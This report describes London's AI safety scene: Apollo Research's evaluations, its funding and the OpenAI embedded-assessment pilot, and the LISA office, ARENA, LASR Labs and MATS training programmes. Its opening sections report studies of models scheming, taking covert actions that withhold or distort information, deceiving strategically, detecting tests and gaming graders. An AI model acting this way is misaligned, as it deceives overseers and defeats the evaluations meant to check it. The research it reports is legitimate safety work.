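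Apollo had said in 2023 that it would first examine whether models were able to scheme, and this study showed that they were. The study was not designed to measure how models behave without nudging, which limits what these numbers mean. Some critics added that the models were merely acting out the evil machines in stories from their training data. Apollo answered that a model playing an evil AI could still cause real harm. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks role-play makes the behaviour harmless, but whether the models were role-playing still matters for the remedy, because a role that a model adopts under odd prompts may be easier to train away than a lasting aim.

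In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of how to reduce scheming in AI models. They counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, across dozens of scenarios. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed behaviour resembling scheming. The researchers then tried deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. This cut covert actions by up to 30 times, as *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports, but did not eliminate them.

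The best result was a thirtyfold cut in covert actions, which are only a proxy for scheming. The more serious problem is that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is, and the training may have reduced covert actions partly by making models more sensitive to signs of observation. Apollo Research acknowledged that this complicated the results.

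Models' ability to recognise tests has since become a bigger problem. Apollo found strong evidence of it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and in May 2026 it recorded its highest rate so far in Meta's Muse Spark. In July 2026 Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models makes them more likely to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour was falling at the time, and this finding makes it harder to tell whether models are becoming better aligned or better at passing tests. Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

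### Working for the companies it tests

By July 2026, Apollo listed its contributions to 16 system cards, of which twelve were OpenAI's, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. Most of its published assessments concern one company, which raises a fair question about how independent an evaluator it can be.

Apollo believes evaluators should charge for their work, as auditors do in other industries. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for the market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It accepts no separate grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's models.

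These rules stop a laboratory from buying a particular verdict, but it can still choose another evaluator next time if it dislikes the findings. Some evidence suggests that Apollo has not softened its findings to keep clients. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and within months it was assessing another Anthropic model. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. However, outsiders cannot see findings left out of system cards.

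An evaluator that took no money would still need access to the models. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises the related problem that evaluators often lack privacy from the developers whose systems they examine. A developer that can see the tests may be able to prepare a model for them, which makes it hard to trust the results or the evaluator's independence.

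The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. It also considers the science too immature for any evaluator to certify that a model is safe. Some people who worry about human extinction from AI argue that evaluations have ended up helping the companies they were supposed to restrain.

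Apollo's finances have since become more commercial. At its launch, it said that it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropy or public money and that trying to maximise profits would create "obvious perverse incentives", but it kept open the option of becoming a company. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form, because it did not think a non-profit could meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents.

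This adds a conflict of interest, because Apollo is offering its products first to companies at the forefront of building or using agents, which may include the laboratories whose models it evaluates. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It plans to add a second mission director if the board grows to six. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's official advisers since 2024. He knows the work well but is less of an outsider than the role suggests, and the other two directors could presumably outvote him.

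### The pilot inside OpenAI

Apollo Research was still recruiting researchers and engineers in London at the start of 2026. It reported that by May it also had an office in San Francisco, where AISI had announced one two years earlier.

Apollo no longer believed that testing a finished model was enough, so closeness to the laboratories now mattered more. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It concluded that evaluators needed the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like" access on 12 September.

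OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Apollo and METR evaluate frontier models, Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory. Six people from Apollo were to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

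Apollo planned two public reports. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce did not get all the access it wanted, although it takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

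By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen of OpenAI said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision still under discussion. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, sided with Apollo and said the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was there to check.

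Apollo joined the pilot even though it had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo criticised OpenAI, the company whose models it tests most often, which is a good sign of independence. But OpenAI still decided how much Apollo could examine, and the two were negotiating over it.

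## The London Initiative for Safe AI and the programmes it hosted

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, opened in September 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research, the small research company Leap Labs, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Independent researchers also worked there, as did remote employees of universities and companies. Several training programmes used the office too, so newcomers met people who might later hire them.

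LISA later moved to a larger office near Old Street, in Shoreditch, and by September 2024 the office held about 80 to 100 people. By its own count, LISA had individual researchers from more than 50 outside organisations and universities in early 2025. It became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's entry *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

Most of LISA's known grant money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, which first gave £640,000 over two years for the shared office. It added £563,600 in July 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025), bringing the total to almost £2.5 million. LISA also charges long-term residents, at rates that depend on their circumstances.

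### The case for London

In LISA's announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices. It also had many capable engineers and researchers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or did not want to move to California because of visas, partners or family. Government was close by, and visitors from Europe and the rest of Britain could reach the city easily. But nobody had invested much in places for these engineers and researchers to work.

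The most concrete argument for London is about visas. MATS, the mentoring programme, says foreigners can get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limits visits to three. This suits a training programme but doesn't help participants who want to work in London afterwards. AISI advertised research posts without visa sponsorship, so a foreign researcher could train in London for half a year and then be unable to apply to one of the city's main safety employers.

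The advantage also depends on the programme. According to *Summer 2025*, MATS offered the London office to people who had trouble getting an American visa, but it gave visa support for Berkeley but not for London. London was therefore a useful fallback mainly for people who could enter Britain without that support.

Some people thought AISI would make LISA redundant. Fox and colleagues replied that AISI evaluated frontier models, whereas LISA would house fundamental research, and that the two already worked together through Apollo. That distinction has weakened, since AISI now also does alignment research and Apollo, LISA's best-known resident, mostly runs evaluations. But LISA was useful because of who worked there, even if their research overlapped with AISI's. AISI does not rent desks to start-ups or independent researchers, and it has hired people from LISA.

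A reader of LISA's announcement worried instead that the plan had too many stages for such a fast-moving field. Training someone, finding them collaborators and waiting for their research to influence a laboratory can easily take years.

### ARENA

A good programmer who knows little about AI safety research might start with ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its second course ran for six weeks in May and June 2023 in MATS's existing London office. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that the course had been expensive and that desks at LISA would make the next one cheaper. OpenAI hired one participant soon afterwards for its team that tested dangerous capabilities.

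The course now lasts five weeks:

- The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks.
- In the second, participants build a language model from scratch and practise interpretability by reproducing results from well-known papers.
- The third week is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It includes the method developers use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.
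- In the fourth, participants design evaluations and run them with Inspect, AISI's free software. ARENA added this week in 2024 because it knew of no good teaching material on the subject.
- The last week is for participants' own projects and for careers advice, including talks by employers such as Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn.

Participants program in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. The table gives the results of four courses held at LISA.

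| Course | Applications | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 |
| September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 0 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 |

The last column is a poor measure of what the course achieved. ARENA acknowledges that all six people with jobs in summer 2026 had their offers before the course began. It credits the course, or the weeks at LISA, with starting two other people's hiring processes and calls these "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been offered a job. The four people with jobs in 2025 included some who were continuing in work they already had.

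ARENA's evidence on skills comes from surveys. In September 2025 participants rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.1 after it. Their ratings rose from 3.2 to 5.8 in reinforcement learning and from 4.2 to 7.0 in evaluations. ARENA noted that these figures may understate the gains, because people who learn more about a subject also discover how little they knew, and so may have rated themselves too high at first. For the next course ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low and about right.

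That is mildly reassuring, but nobody tested whether participants could do what they said they could. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-report in 2023, and three years later the reports still relied mainly on surveys. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test. A practical exam at the start and end of the course would be more informative than more self-ratings.

Participants in summer 2026 estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. Estimates by subject ranged from 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning to only 1.3 for evaluations, which took up a full week of the course. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. This is plausible, and would explain why ARENA pays to bring people to London when its teaching materials are free online.

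### LASR Labs

ARENA teaches skills, but most participants leave without research to show an employer. Some go on to London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, a 13-week, full-time, in-person programme at LISA where they can produce some. Participants spend the first week learning to judge which research projects are worth doing, then say which they prefer. The organisers put them in teams of three or four, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper under an experienced supervisor.

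LASR Labs paid participants an £11,000 stipend in its spring 2025 round and provided food, office space and travel. By August 2026 it was offering £15,000 for its next round. It also supported foreign participants' visas under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a British route for temporary placements. Its supervisors have come from DeepMind, AISI, Apollo and universities, so participants work closely with people at several possible employers.

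LASR Labs has a good publication record for a three-month programme. Four of its five 2023 groups had papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, or at workshops attached to NeurIPS, another leading conference. All the 2024 groups had submitted papers by the time it advertised the next round. In 2025, LASR teams had three papers in the main NeurIPS conference, which has a much higher standard than the workshops. The organisers chose one of the three for a talk.

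LASR Labs also says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including AISI, Apollo and OpenAI. It doesn't say how many alumni it traced, or whether it counts a short grant the same as a permanent job. The papers are better evidence because outside reviewers judged them.

Two smaller programmes have also worked from LISA. Pivotal runs a research fellowship, and Catalyze Impact helps people start new AI safety organisations. By 2025, ARENA alumni had moved on to Pivotal, LASR Labs and MATS.

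### The 2024 MATS extension

MATS is the most established of these programmes, and for most of this period its main ten-week course was in Berkeley. London hosted the extension phase, in which selected scholars continue their projects with more independence and less contact with their mentors. MATS studied the April to July 2024 extension in some detail.

Fifty scholars applied and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Sixteen of the 36 (about 45%) chose LISA, another 11% worked in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% used it regularly and 17% hardly went there.

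Two research managers in London met scholars weekly to help them plan their work, prepare papers and deal with problems they might not want to raise with a mentor. The scholars also visited DeepMind's London office to discuss their projects with its safety researchers. Many said they finished a project only during the extension, because ten weeks in Berkeley had just been enough time to start one.

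About 75% of the 36 scholars published their work as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also reports a figure of 57% for conference papers, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published (about 15 scholars) and in another as a share of the whole cohort (about 21). The difference is large enough to affect comparisons with LASR Labs.

Five months after the extension, 18 scholars answered questions about their careers. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some related work, and three (17%) had no job. A third of the respondents were doing independent research, which often depends on short-term grants. One scholar had co-founded the research organisation Decode Research.

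Half the cohort did not answer, so the true share working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the missing 18 did, to 81%, if all of them did. MATS warns about the small sample and self-selection among respondents. It also does not report the London scholars' careers separately, so the survey cannot show whether working at LISA helped.

London is no longer used only for finishing projects. MATS's *Autumn 2026* announced a ten-week course in both cities, from 28 September to 4 December. Extensions now last six to twelve months, and MATS says more than 80% of fellows receive one.

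### Would these people have got there anyway?

None of the three programmes has published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. This is the main weakness in all their career figures, because the programmes select people who are already able and committed. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, but some would surely have done so without MATS.

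The programmes also share alumni. In one tally of 647 AI safety fellowship participants, 139 had done more than one fellowship. If someone takes ARENA, then LASR Labs, then MATS before joining AISI, all three programmes can count the job as a success.

It would not be hard to compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected. ARENA, for example, had 571 applicants for its summer 2026 course and could follow the careers of those it only just turned down. Until someone makes this comparison, the safest conclusion is that the programmes help people produce research and meet employers. We don't know how many researchers they have brought into the field who would not otherwise have joined.

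Information on cost is also incomplete. A reader of the autumn 2024 report asked ARENA how much money it had taken to get its results, and ARENA answered that it was confident its course was among the most cost-effective of its kind. Open Philanthropy's grant was reportedly £245,895, or about £7,450 per participant if it paid for that course alone. That seems reasonable for five weeks of teaching, food and housing in London, but it is hard to judge whether the course was cost-effective without knowing what difference it made.

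### Crowding, money and jobs

LISA's popularity has made it harder to work there. In summer 2026, four ARENA participants complained that crowding affected their concentration, and people mentioned talks held right beside the desks. Participants still rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average, down from 9.9 in January. Many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner, so a quieter office with fewer people might suit them less.

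Dependence on one funder is a more serious risk. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded LISA and ARENA and supported MATS scholars. LISA's rental income offers less protection than it seems to, because some tenants pay with money from the same funder. MATS scholars, for example, received individual invoices for their desks during the 2024 extension. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, the office and its tenants could lose their funding at the same time.

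The same few people also run much of this network. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, co-founded LISA and sits on its board, and MATS lists him as an adviser to Catalyze and Pivotal. James Fox, who helped found LISA, directed ARENA in 2024. This overlap must have made it much easier to set up so many programmes quickly, but it also means that few people in the network are well placed to tell a funder that one of the programmes isn't working.

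Jobs remained scarce throughout the period. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that posts at the top safety laboratories were rare and highly competitive, and LISA gave the lack of openings as a reason for supporting independent researchers. Most scholars in the 2024 extension hoped to join a leading AI laboratory. MATS found no clear case of anyone with this plan succeeding, though one scholar took a technical job at a laboratory outside safety.

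In 2024, after Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI topped the list of employers in a survey of MATS scholars, some commenters asked whether the programme was becoming a training service for companies that could easily afford to do their own recruiting. They thought government institutes, policy work and new organisations needed people more.

The organisers replied that many scholars worked on subjects where the laboratories had the best teams, and that MATS had tried to recruit more AI governance mentors but found few available. They added that only 3.7% of surveyed alumni worked on making AI more capable. In a later alumni survey, MATS named three such people, two of them on Anthropic teams that do pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. LISA's founders likewise said that part of their mission was to help residents get safety jobs in industry, and that they would support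 research that industry neglected.

The low number is evidence against the fear that safety programmes mostly train people to build more powerful AI, but not against the point about where safety researchers are most needed, or Geoffrey Irving's concern that safety work inside a laboratory can also speed up AI progress.

### How large London's safety community is

MATS calls London the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area but gives no figures. A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations, which put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time staff, allows a rough estimate. The table totals the organisations in that count based mainly in London.

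| Organisation | Technical staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | – |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | – | 15 |
| Conjecture | 10 | – |
| LISA and related programmes | 10 | – |
| ControlAI | – | 10 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | – | 5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | 5 |
| ARIA, a government research agency | 1 | – |
| Total | 120 | 70 |

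The total of 190, about 17% of the field, is probably too low. AISI alone reported more than 100 technical staff by 2026, twice the number in the table. The count has no figure for safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in London, and it omits academics and others who work on safety at organisations without that label, most people on short programmes, and many of the independent researchers at LISA.

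The table excludes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which would add as many as 40 people, because its staff count isn't broken down by location, although GovAI tried out a new London office in 2025. Other figures in the table may be too high, since some of DeepMind's safety staff work abroad and the Ada Lovelace Institute studies much more than the most advanced AI.

The number in late 2025 was therefore plausibly between 200 and 350 people, depending mostly on how many safety staff the American companies employ in the city. It has probably risen since, because OpenAI is making London its largest research centre outside the United States, as ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports. More than 200 people attended a research meeting described in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), but they included policymakers and may have included many visitors.

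The count supports MATS's claim about London's rank. No other city outside the Bay Area appears to have even half as many listed staff as London. But the count covers China poorly, and a fuller list could make Beijing look considerably larger.
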